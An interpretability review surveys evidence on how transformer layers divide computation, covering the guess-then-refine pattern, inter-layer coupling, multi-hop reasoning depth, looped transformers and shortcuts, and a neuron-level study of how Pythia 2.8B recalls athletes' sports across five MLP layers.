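If the second half only refines a prediction, the first half should already have produced something close to the answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using the tuned lens on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the end. By the final layer, almost 80% of these early predictions had changed. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

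It is unclear whether the model itself does the guessing. Each tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, and when the stream contains little relevant information, the lens does best by predicting common words. Gupta and colleagues cut the influence of the most frequent token by a factor of 1,000 when they retrained the lens, and common words still dominated. This makes a quirk of the lens's training a less likely explanation. But the result may only reflect how little information the early stream contains about the next token, and it could occur even if the later layers didn't use the guess.

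The experiment on multiple-choice questions does not depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues copied the residual stream at the answer position while a model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter after insertions in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after insertions past a certain layer around the middle. The early layers had therefore determined which kinds of answer were possible, and the later layers selected among them.

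A late refinement, such as choosing between A and D, may change the probabilities only slightly, but it decides whether the answer is right. Lens readings show a similar division for ordinary text. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, when the next word was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In three-token answers, the first token needed the most layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the tokens first emerged at about layers 27, 20 and 12, presumably because each was easier to predict given the ones before it.

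### Computation that needs several layers

The evidence so far suggests that most layers are loosely coupled, at least in the second half. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, found substantial coupling when they isolated the part of a layer's output that exists only because other layers ran before it. For two neighbouring layers i and j, with g_i(h) for what layer i adds to the stream h, that part is

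U = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

If U is zero, layer j writes the same thing whether or not layer i has run. Dividing the length of U by the length of layer j's normal output gives the same ratio that Csordás and colleagues used for the layer directly above a skipped one. Kim and Lim extended the idea to groups of three or more. For three layers they took the output of all three, subtracted the output of each pair, added back the output of each single layer, and subtracted the original stream:

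U₁₂₃ = F₁₂₃ − (F₁₂ + F₁₃ + F₂₃) + (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) − h

F₁₂ is the stream after layers 1 and 2 alone, and the other subscripts follow the same pattern. The subtraction removes everything that single layers or pairs can explain and leaves the part that needs all three.

They measured this in seven models, including five Pythia models, at several points in training. For pairs, the ratio rose from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the first checkpoint to between 0.52 and 0.80 at the last. For groups of six, it rose from between 0.02 and 0.07 to between 0.37 and 1.40. Training therefore makes layers depend on one another more, which seems to count against a picture of independent refinements. (The ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the layer's output.)

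Kim and Lim then subtracted U from the stream and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. For every model and group size, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity rose by a factor of 809 with U and 2 with the random vector. For groups of six, the factors were 1,253 with U and 898 with the random vector, so a change that large ruins the model's predictions in almost any direction. In Amber-7B the effect was small, at most a factor of 2.7.

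The location of the coupling helps reconcile this with the skipping experiments. In Pythia-410M, the coupling became concentrated in a band of early layers during training. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the four consecutive layers with the strongest coupling, 3 to 6, raised perplexity from 19 to more than 8,000. Deleting the four with the weakest coupling, 22 to 25, raised it to 40. The pattern was reversed in Amber-7B, where coupling was strongest in layers 27 to 30. Kim and Lim measured only adjacent layers, so their study didn't cover the distant pairs that Csordás and colleagues noticed.

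Coupling alone is not enough to tell whether a later layer builds a new feature or corrects an old one. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by specifying the earlier and later features in advance. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, on a task about months. At layer 15 the model had a representation combining two parts of the problem, and a representation combining three parts emerged around layer 18. When the researchers removed the two-part representation at layer 15, the three-part one did not emerge at layer 18 and recovered only slightly afterwards. This is a clear case of a later feature depending on an earlier one, although the test did not identify which sublayers built either feature.

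### Stages made of several layers

Deleting and swapping layers does the least harm in the middle of a model. Lad and colleagues used this, together with several other measurements, to propose that models of many kinds work through four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes to the last few tokens; deleting the first layer is catastrophic |
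| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from the context | Probes for meaning improve, but the provisional prediction stays uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the prediction narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply, and MLP outputs grow |

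For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined. For the third, they looked for neurons whose output vectors strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. These appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way up. For the fourth, they ran each layer in a block of five twice before moving on to the next. Repeating layers in the second half of a model made its final prediction more confident, as we would expect if those layers sharpen it.

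The first stage, joining the pieces of a word, takes more layers in some models than in others. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced this stage in twelve models. It took one to five layers in models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position, and five to ten in models with an older, learned encoding. In Llama2-7B it took place at layer 1. A single early layer can therefore complete a recognizable step in some models but not in others.

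The stages are a reason to treat a block of several layers as the unit to interpret. If swapping two neighbouring layers does little harm, neither needs the other to run first, and what they have in common may be easier to describe than what each does alone. The idea is older than transformers. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) describes stages in image networks, where the first layer of a stage gives a noisy estimate of a representation and the next layers refine it. Lad and colleagues also found groups of adjacent layers that represent the same inputs similarly.

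Lad and colleagues swapped layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL and compared each MLP's output before and after the swap. In the feature engineering stage, an MLP moved to an earlier position produced output closer to that of the layer it replaced than to its own original output. Its output therefore depends heavily on what the residual stream contains when it runs, so a description of its usual output would partly describe its position in the network.

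From the prediction ensembling stage onwards, by contrast, MLPs wrote much the same output after a swap as before it, and that output was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. A single MLP in this stage should therefore be easier to interpret on its own, which fits the finding that layers in the second half depend little on one another. But its features may still be spread over many neurons. When Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", groups of token-promoting neurons did better than any one of them.

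The boundaries between stages are approximate. Lad and colleagues note that several stages can overlap within one layer and that individual tokens may take different routes. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest these differences could be large. If "the" is usually the top prediction by layer 5 and a noun only by layer 20, an MLP in layer 12 may be refining a prediction for one token while helping build features for another.

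## Do harder problems use more layers?

Suppose someone asks a language model for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". To look up the spouse, the model first has to identify the performer, John Lennon. The question has two hops, and John Lennon is its bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the question doesn't name. If the model does the lookups in order, and each is a nonlinear step that uses the previous result, a question with k hops takes at least k successive steps. The longest chain of hops that a model can complete would then be a lower bound on its hierarchy depth.

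This works only for answers that the model gives in a single pass through its layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token starts another pass from the bottom layer, and the layer count no longer limits the number of steps. Researchers who use this method therefore stop the model from writing anything before its answer.

Even in a single pass, a model may need fewer than k steps. Attention lets it work at several token positions at once, so it can combine relations before it knows whom they apply to. For example, "the brother of the father" means "uncle" for any person. With ten family relations in a row, a model could merge neighbouring pairs simultaneously, leaving five relations, then three, two and one. That takes four rounds instead of nine, and in general the number of rounds grows with log₂ k. Family relations are easy to merge because the result is again one of a few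 relations. But merging the two relations in "the spouse of the performer of" would take a table with an entry for every song.

A model can also reach the answer by a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may have appeared near "United States" so often in training that the model answers correctly without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

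### Artificial chains of two, three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented all the facts to rule out remembered answers. The larger of their two datasets has 500 people, each with 20 relations to other people, such as "instructor" or "advisor". They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on all these facts and a sample of multi-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?", and then tested it on questions it had not seen.

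The model learned chains of every length, but longer chains took far more training examples. The table gives the smallest training set the team tried that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Questions with more hops need more training examples mainly because the number of possible relation sequences grows 20-fold with each hop. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. On the smaller dataset, models with 24 and 36 layers needed as many examples as the 12-layer model. Teaching two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions cut the number of four-hop examples needed from 2 million to 100,000.

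To see how many layers a chain needs, the team trained shallower models on the smaller dataset and measured their accuracy:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

A model needs three layers to get above 90% on two hops, four layers on three hops and five on four hops. The claim that the required depth grows linearly is based on only these three points. With the 80% threshold that the team used for the amount of data, four hops would need no more layers than three hops. The shallow models also received only as much data as a 12-layer model needs, so they might have done better with more data.

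Yao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. In their questions the relations come before the person's name, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The model therefore processes the relations without knowing the person, and the last four tokens have to collect whatever they need about the relations through attention. If the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person, L layers with H heads, a width of d and p bits per number can deliver at most 4LpdH bits. These bits have to identify the combined effect of all k relations. The team constructed a pair of relations for which chains of length k have at least (3/2)^k different combined effects, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

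L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The bound grows linearly with k, but it is far too weak to explain the table. For Yao and colleagues' 12-layer model, which has a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million with 16-bit numbers, so the theorem would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The theorem also covers only the worst case, so a shortcut with few layers may exist for some sets of relations. Yao and colleagues leave open whether the assumption about attention is necessary.

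The mechanism the model learned explains the table better. For four-hop questions, the team replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from another question that differed in only one entity along the chain. Changing the first entity had the most effect at layer 1, changing the second at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth at higher layers. This is good evidence that the network performs the hops in order, but it does not show which MLPs perform them, because each replacement changed the whole stream.

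### Family stories with up to ten hops

Neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found that pretrained models use more layers on harder questions. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this again with tighter control over difficulty in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*. They generated short stories in which each sentence gives one family relation and the last sentence stops before stating how two of the people are related. If Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the missing word is "daughter". The stories had two to ten hops, and every answer was a single token.

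The team applied the logit lens to models of up to 14 billion parameters. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct word became the top prediction several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for every story length, but those models solved few of the stories.

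Curth and colleagues therefore disagree with Hu and colleagues only about some models. They suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because their benchmarks, such as school arithmetic and competition mathematics, defined difficulty loosely and because they averaged their measures over many tokens. Most tokens in a written solution are probably easy to predict, so averaging would hide a shift at the few that need a long chain. Curth and colleagues also consider the direction and size of layer updates harder to interpret than the logit lens.

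But the logit lens shows when the right word overtakes its competitors, and a model that is less certain about long stories will reach that point later even if its layers do the same computation. The final layers can also change the outcome for other reasons. In Phi-4-Reasoning, some middle layers gave the right answer to as many as half of the ten-hop stories, but the last layer did so for only 10%, often because the model output a blank instead.

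Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then restored the original residual stream at one token and layer at a time to find the layer where information leaves the changed word. In longer stories it left in earlier layers. The models therefore seem to start combining relations sooner when the chain is long, which uses more of their depth without making them finish later. However, the first stories contained only brothers and sisters. A brother's sister's brother is still a brother, so a ten-hop story was longer than a two-hop story but required hardly any more reasoning. With more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final token earlier.

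Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories from the task made the pattern clearer. Models trained by updating all the weights solved longer stories in later layers, but lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops. Other models were trained with LoRA, a method that makes small changes to selected weights, applied only to attention. These solved stories of every length at about the same depth and also handled the longer ones, although the longer stories may contain shortcuts because each family has only three generations. So a ten-hop story need not take more layers than a two-hop story before the answer becomes readable. One likely reason is that the trained models combined relations at earlier words, before they reached the question.

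### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

If a model carries out the hops in order, a bridge entity should appear in its residual stream before the answer that depends on it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found many cases where the answer appears first. They ran questions of two to four hops through GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B and kept those for which the model got both the whole question and each individual fact right. They used Patchscopes to find out which entities a vector in the residual stream encodes. This method copies the vector into a different prompt, and the model then describes it. An entity counts as readable if the description mentions it.

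In Llama3-8B, the first bridge entity of a four-hop question became readable at layer 5.6 on average, at the last token of the question's subject. The final answer became readable earlier, at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. For two-hop questions, the bridge entity came first on average, as expected, at layer 4.6, and the answer became readable at layer 10.1. The answer became readable before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

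To explain this, the team proposes that MLPs in the lower layers first retrieve many facts related to the text so far, including some that belong to later hops, and attention in the higher layers then picks out the one that answers the question. An answer that appears early would then be one of many candidates. For example, "Yoko Ono" might enter the residual stream because the question mentions "Imagine" and a spouse, before the model has identified John Lennon.

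The evidence for very early answers is not strong. Patchscopes is noisy in the lower layers, where the model may describe a common country or city that happens to be the right answer. After the team discarded the 90% of descriptions that were least similar to the question, the gap in Llama's four-hop averages shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. In GPT-J, the four-hop averages were in the expected order, with the first bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

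The early candidates also seem to matter less in Llama3-8B, the better model, than in GPT-J. Liu, Liu and colleagues corrupted activations in the lower layers, either at the subject or at the last few tokens, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J the last few tokens mattered more than the subject, especially for longer chains, but in Llama3-8B they mattered much less. The team describes its reading of the early signal as a hypothesis.

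Still, the result weakens the case for using the number of hops as a lower bound on hierarchy depth. If the model can produce a candidate answer before it has the bridge entity, it does not always compute the answer from the bridge entity, so a two-hop question need not be two levels deep.

### How many hops models manage without writing

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) removes more of the shortcuts than earlier tests. Its questions have one to six hops and are built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It excludes every chain in which two entities that are not neighbours in the chain have a direct link in Wikidata, and it tests each model only on chains whose individual facts the model could recall. With reasoning switched off, large DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with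 four or more hops.

Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, did better than that on the older questions used in *Layer-Order Inversion*. It correctly answered 275 of the 672 four-hop questions whose facts it knew, or 41%. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many of the older questions have shortcuts.

The same large models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. All three models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops, and Kimi answered 58% with five. So the number of layers cannot explain why these models stop at two hops when they rely on memory. Attention can read a fact in the prompt from any layer, but a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

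Small models do poorly even on two-hop problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports results on a task in which the model follows a link and then retrieves a birth year. Guessing gives 33% accuracy, and only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went well beyond these results. Subramani asked it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 questions, at least 20 times each, with an instruction to give the answer as the very first token. The interface reported no reasoning tokens for any sample. One family of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave a certain airport its name. Each row of the table adds one lookup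 to the row above:

| How the question identifies the airport's city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the same capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the same capital on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two to three. The study is small and informal, and Subramani wrote the questions without a systematic design. Most surnames have four to nine letters, so the lowest scores above zero could come from guessing.

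Two other tests favour Astra. On a test of chained lookups with up to ten hops, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a score of 100% for Astra and 63% for GPT-5.5. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) The blog post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test of long calculations in which each line changes a variable. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4 before its success rate fell to half. Some of this came from statistical tricks that predict the result without doing every step. In versions designed to block those tricks, Astra's lead over the other models was still about threefold.

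Yet OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in the post, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, most of the improvement must come from better use of the available depth. Astra may be a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times in each pass, but Raschka treats this as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*.

### An 80-hop chain that was mostly a shortcut

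Looping can lengthen a chain because each pass through the layers can look up another fact. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers from scratch on invented facts. Each model runs a block of four layers several times. In an early version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. One of them had trained with four loops, or 16 layers in total. If it also used four loops at test time, it would have had to complete five hops per layer.

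To find out how, the researchers took a 60-hop question and replaced the hidden state at one position and layer at a time with the state from an unrelated question. Only replacements near the end of the list of relations had a large effect, so the model was predicting the answer from the last few relations rather than the whole chain.

This works whenever chains with different starting points tend to end at the same entity. Suppose there are 200 entities and each relation sends every entity to a random target. After one relation about 127 entities are still possible, after two about 94, and after 60 a handful. The last relations then almost determine the answer, wherever the chain began.

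Kohli and colleagues fixed this by making each relation a permutation, so that no two entities share a target and all 200 remain possible answers after any number of hops. On the new data, a model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 hops, and it reached 24 with more loops at test time. These models still handled longer chains than ordinary transformers with the same number of layers per pass, but they fell far short of 80.

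A high score on long chains therefore proves little about depth until someone has checked that the model uses the whole chain. This check requires access to the model's activations, so nobody outside OpenAI can run it on Astra. Astra's results are thus weaker evidence about hierarchy depth than the small models' results, even though its chains are made of real facts.

### What a long chain implies for a single layer

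In the experiments that control for shortcuts, each hop takes one or two layers. Yao and colleagues' models needed one more layer than the number of hops, and Kohli and colleagues' model looped a four-layer block eight times, for a total of 32 layers, to handle 16 hops. The grammar construction of Nandakumar and colleagues also fits a layer count that grows in proportion to the length of the chain. At two layers per hop, a five-hop answer would use about ten layers, while Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Understanding the question also takes steps, and other tasks may have longer chains, so ten is not an upper limit. But the multi-hop evidence gives no reason to think that the feature hierarchy extends through all the layers of a large model.

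Even when a task needs a long chain of hops, their order doesn't make each MLP easy to interpret, because a layer's role can change with the question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions about some of them. By layer 5, the bridge entity could be read with the logit lens. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream at each layer to the final residual stream. For questions about a single fact, the map from layer 5 was almost perfect, so the layers above it only converted a finished answer into the output format. For two-hop questions the fit was much worse, because those layers still had to combine the bridge entity with the second relation. A researcher who studied an upper MLP only on single facts would see the format conversion but miss the layer's role in two-hop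 questions.

The fit for two-hop questions improved gradually over the layers after layer 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model completes the second hop progressively. If they are right, a single hop is spread over several layers even in a network with few layers. However, the fit would improve towards the top in any case, since fewer layers remain.

Composition may also lead a model to store the same fact at different depths. In the same experiment, the model failed on new two-hop questions if it had seen the second fact only by itself in training, even though it could recall that fact perfectly. The lower layers had stored the fact, but the upper layers, which needed it for the second hop, had no access to it. The model answered these questions too when the upper four layers shared weights with the lower four. An ordinary transformer doesn't share weights between layers,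 so it may have to store a fact twice to use it at either hop. An MLP in the upper layers would then contain only those facts from the lower layers that had served as second hops in training.

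## Factual recall spread over five MLP layers

Looking up even a single fact can take several layers. In *Fact Finding*, a series of blog posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind studied how a language model recalls an athlete's sport from their name. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers and tried to explain them neuron by neuron, but largely failed.

### Reducing the task to five MLPs

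The team used Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, because it was the smallest that could correctly name the sport of many athletes. Each prompt gave one example about golf, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

Google DeepMind researchers first traced the answer back to a few attention heads that had most of the direct effect on it. The most important, head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20), reads the residual stream at the last token of the name. The researchers combined this head's weights with the unembedding to get a linear probe for the sport. When the probe replaced everything from layer 16 upwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

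When applied to lower layers, the probe was already about 90% accurate after layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. It did nearly as well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model seems to retrieve the sport whenever it processes the name. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly, and left only MLPs between layer 2 and the probe.

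The input to this stack is simple for athletes whose names have two tokens. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the position of the surname, so the stream entering MLP 2 is approximately

h = f(first name) + g(surname)

where f and g are tables with one vector per token. MLPs 2 to 6 each add their output to h, and the probe reads the result. This reduced model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, compared with 33% for random guessing.

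The number five is partly the researchers' choice. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with each extra MLP, up to 94%, and they say they could have stopped at almost any layer from 4 to 15. If one layer completed the lookup, there would have been an obvious place to stop.

### Two hypotheses

The MLPs have to compute a nonlinear function, because the sport depends on the combination of names, as in the Michael Jordan example in the first section. The team considered two ways the MLPs might do this.

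Under single-step detokenization, neurons act as AND gates on the tokens of the name and write out every fact the model knows about the athlete. To store more athletes than it has neurons, the model uses each neuron for several athletes. For example, a neuron that computes (Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan) would also fire for Tim Jordan. But each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so the correct facts add up and the errors mostly cancel. Because every neuron reads the tokens directly, a single large MLP could do this. The five MLPs would only divide up the neurons, much as Hänni and colleagues' design lets a network spread AND gates over many layers.

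Under the other hypothesis, hash-and-lookup, the early MLPs would act as a hash function, which turns similar inputs into outputs that look random and unrelated. They would give each name a direction nearly at right angles to those of all other names, including names that share a token with it. Later MLPs would map these directions to facts. For example, the input weights of a baseball neuron could be the sum of the hashed directions of all the baseball players. Hashing doesn't require knowing anything about the athletes, and even an MLP with random weights should do it reasonably well.

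| | Single-step detokenization | Hash-and-lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Do later MLPs depend on earlier ones? | No | Yes |
| Which neurons matter for different facts about one athlete? | The same ones | Possibly different ones |
| When can a probe read the sport? | As soon as the first neurons contribute | Only once the lookup starts |

The team stated both hypotheses in an extreme form to make them easy to test, and did not expect either to be exactly true.

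### Testing single-step detokenization

To test whether the MLPs depend on one another, Google DeepMind researchers cut the connections between them one at a time. To cut the connection from MLP 2 to MLP 4, for example, they replaced MLP 2's contribution to MLP 4's input with its average, but let the later attention heads receive MLP 2's real output. The cuts made the model considerably worse, especially when the connection started at MLP 2. They would have had no effect if the MLPs worked in parallel.

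The team pointed out that this result could occur even if MLP 2 computes no intermediate feature. MLP 2 might apply the same simple transformation to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and the later MLPs might have learned to depend on it, so cutting the connection would do damage.

They next collected nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his team, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They set each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 to its average, one at a time, and measured the change in the log-probability of each correct answer. If the same AND gates supplied all nine facts, a neuron that mattered for one fact should matter for the others. But the correlation between the neurons' effects was very low for every pair of facts except one, the years 1984 (when the NBA drafted Jordan) and 1992 (when he played at the Olympics). The test covers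 only one athlete, and other neurons may have compensated for the one set to its average. Still, the low correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that each AND gate outputs everything the model knows about a person.

The third test measured which neurons actually compute an AND. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the surname is Jordan. For any neuron, the non-linear excess is

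E(A and B) − E(not A, B) − E(A, not B) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average activation over names of that kind. The team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames, so "neither" covers about 10,000 names and "A and B" only one. The table works out the excess for three simple neurons:

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
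| AND: ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Linear: 2·is_Michael + 3·is_Jordan + 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 0 |
| OR: active if either token is present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

The excess of a linear neuron is zero whatever its weights. With weights a and b and a constant c, the excess is (a + b + c) − (b + c) − (a + c) + c = 0.

A neuron can have a large excess without computing the AND, because it may only amplify one that an earlier MLP computed. The researchers therefore measured the excess before and after the neuron's GELU and credited the neuron with the increase. For example, if the excess is 0.8 at the GELU's input and 1 at its output, the increase is 0.2. They weighted each neuron's increase by its direct effect on L16H20, added up the results over MLPs 2 to 6, and divided the sum by the total excess that reaches the probe.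 Under single-step detokenization, the neurons that write the answer also compute the ANDs, so this ratio should be close to 100%, but its median was about 23%.

Most of the non-linear excess must therefore pass through at least one earlier MLP. This also makes it less likely that the first test's result is explained by MLP 2 only doubling the surname's vector. In that case, the stream would still be a sum of one term per token, and its excess would be zero apart from the effect of normalization.

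The team warned against relying too much on this measure because it was complicated and involved many subjective choices, though the result held when they varied those choices. For example, they counted a negative excess before the GELU as zero. A neuron could also implement an AND with the slightly negative part of the GELU, but allowing for this did not bring the ratio anywhere near 1.

### Testing hash-and-lookup

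If the early MLPs only hashed names, a probe could not read the sport until the lookup began. The team trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each layer, using 80% of the names for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. Before MLP 2, the probe was right about half the time, which is better than chance, probably because some names contain a token that indicates the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The rise in the earlier layers contradicts pure hashing. The jump suggests that layer 5 is more specialized in lookup, although a single neuron, described below, accounts for part of it.

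Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than made-up combinations of the same first names and surnames. Pure hashing would treat both alike. The difference appeared even in MLP 1, which the reduced model leaves out. The team found that MLP 1 seems to help later attention heads recognize that a name belongs to an athlete, but not look up the sport.

The last prediction did hold. For any linear function F,

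F(Michael Jordan) + F(Tim Duncan) = F(Michael Duncan) + F(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four tokens. Let A and B be two known athletes, and C and D the names made by swapping their surnames. Let C′ and D′ be two unrelated unknown names. The team computed

|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| / |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|

which is 0 if the MLP is linear and about 1 if the swapped names are no closer to the originals than arbitrary names are. For most of the five MLPs it was 0.6 to 0.7. When the researchers shuffled the MLPs' weights at random it was only 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the layers better at breaking up the sum of tokens.

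However, any nonlinear layer, including a set of AND gates, breaks linear structure to some extent. The result also matters when training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one layer. An MLP can give a combination such as "the word 'the' in a mathematical text" its own direction even if the model does nothing with it. Bricken and colleagues found many features of this kind, and an SAE cannot show which of them later layers use.

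The researchers settled on a weaker version of hash-and-lookup, in which the early MLPs break up the sum of tokens and also add some information about the sport, which later MLPs reinforce. Their evidence broadly supports this version, but they admit it is extremely hard to falsify.

### The baseball neuron

Some neurons in the five MLPs had a readable role. The most notable was neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045), which is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Through L16H20, it makes "baseball" more likely and "football" less likely. Fixing the neuron at its average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, lowering the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559.

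The neuron partly amplifies signals from earlier layers. Its input weights have a cosine of 0.46 with its output weights, so it responds to directions similar to the one it writes. But it still separated baseball players from others 83% of the time after the parts of its input weights that matched its output or the baseball directions read by L16H20 were removed, so it also seems to contribute new information.

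The team also tested whether the neuron looks up individual players. They removed from each athlete's residual stream everything in the space spanned by the other 1,500 or so athletes, and the neuron still did better than chance, at about 60%. This result cannot distinguish lookup from amplification, though one of the researchers first took it as a sign of lookup. If each player's vector contains a shared "baseball" direction plus random noise, the other players' vectors need not span that direction exactly, so some of the shared signal survives the removal.

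The neuron also does not seem to represent baseball alone. In news text, it was active in passages about baseball and sometimes other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader suggested that the word "goalkeeping" rules out American football, which would be consistent with the neuron's suppression of "football".

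The neuron explains only part of the jump in probe accuracy at layer 5, and most of the computation remains unexplained. It may be less of an exception than it seemed in 2023, since Arora and colleagues showed that small sets of neurons can account for some behaviours. But their circuits only identify which neurons matter for a task and don't explain how an MLP stores a large table of facts.

### Spread out, but not parallel

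In a comment on the first post, WCargo asked whether MLPs 2 to 6 basically repeat the same computation, with different features overlapping in each layer, so that the model becomes confident after several layers. Nanda replied that this did not seem right, because the layers depend on one another in important ways and cutting the connections between them breaks things.

The reply rules out a purely parallel arrangement, but the layers could still repeat some of the same work. A later MLP could redo part of the lookup while also using the earlier MLPs' outputs. The gradual rise in probe accuracy looks like iterative refinement.

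The tests show that the hierarchy has at least two nonlinear steps, since some neurons use ANDs that earlier MLPs computed, but they give no evidence of five distinct steps. Cunningham expected single MLPs to be hard to interpret when the hierarchy has far fewer steps than there are layers and the layers have no clearly separate roles. Here the layers also depend on one another, which adds a difficulty that simply splitting the computation between them would not. To interpret MLP 5, a researcher needs to know what MLPs 2 to 4 have already done to the name.

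### Treating the layers as one lookup table

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLPs as a single black box that produces a "multi-token embedding", a vector for a name made of several tokens, just as the ordinary embedding gives each token a vector. Later layers can read the person's sport and other attributes from this vector. Researchers would then study which directions in it carry which attributes and how later layers use them, without explaining how the MLPs produced it.

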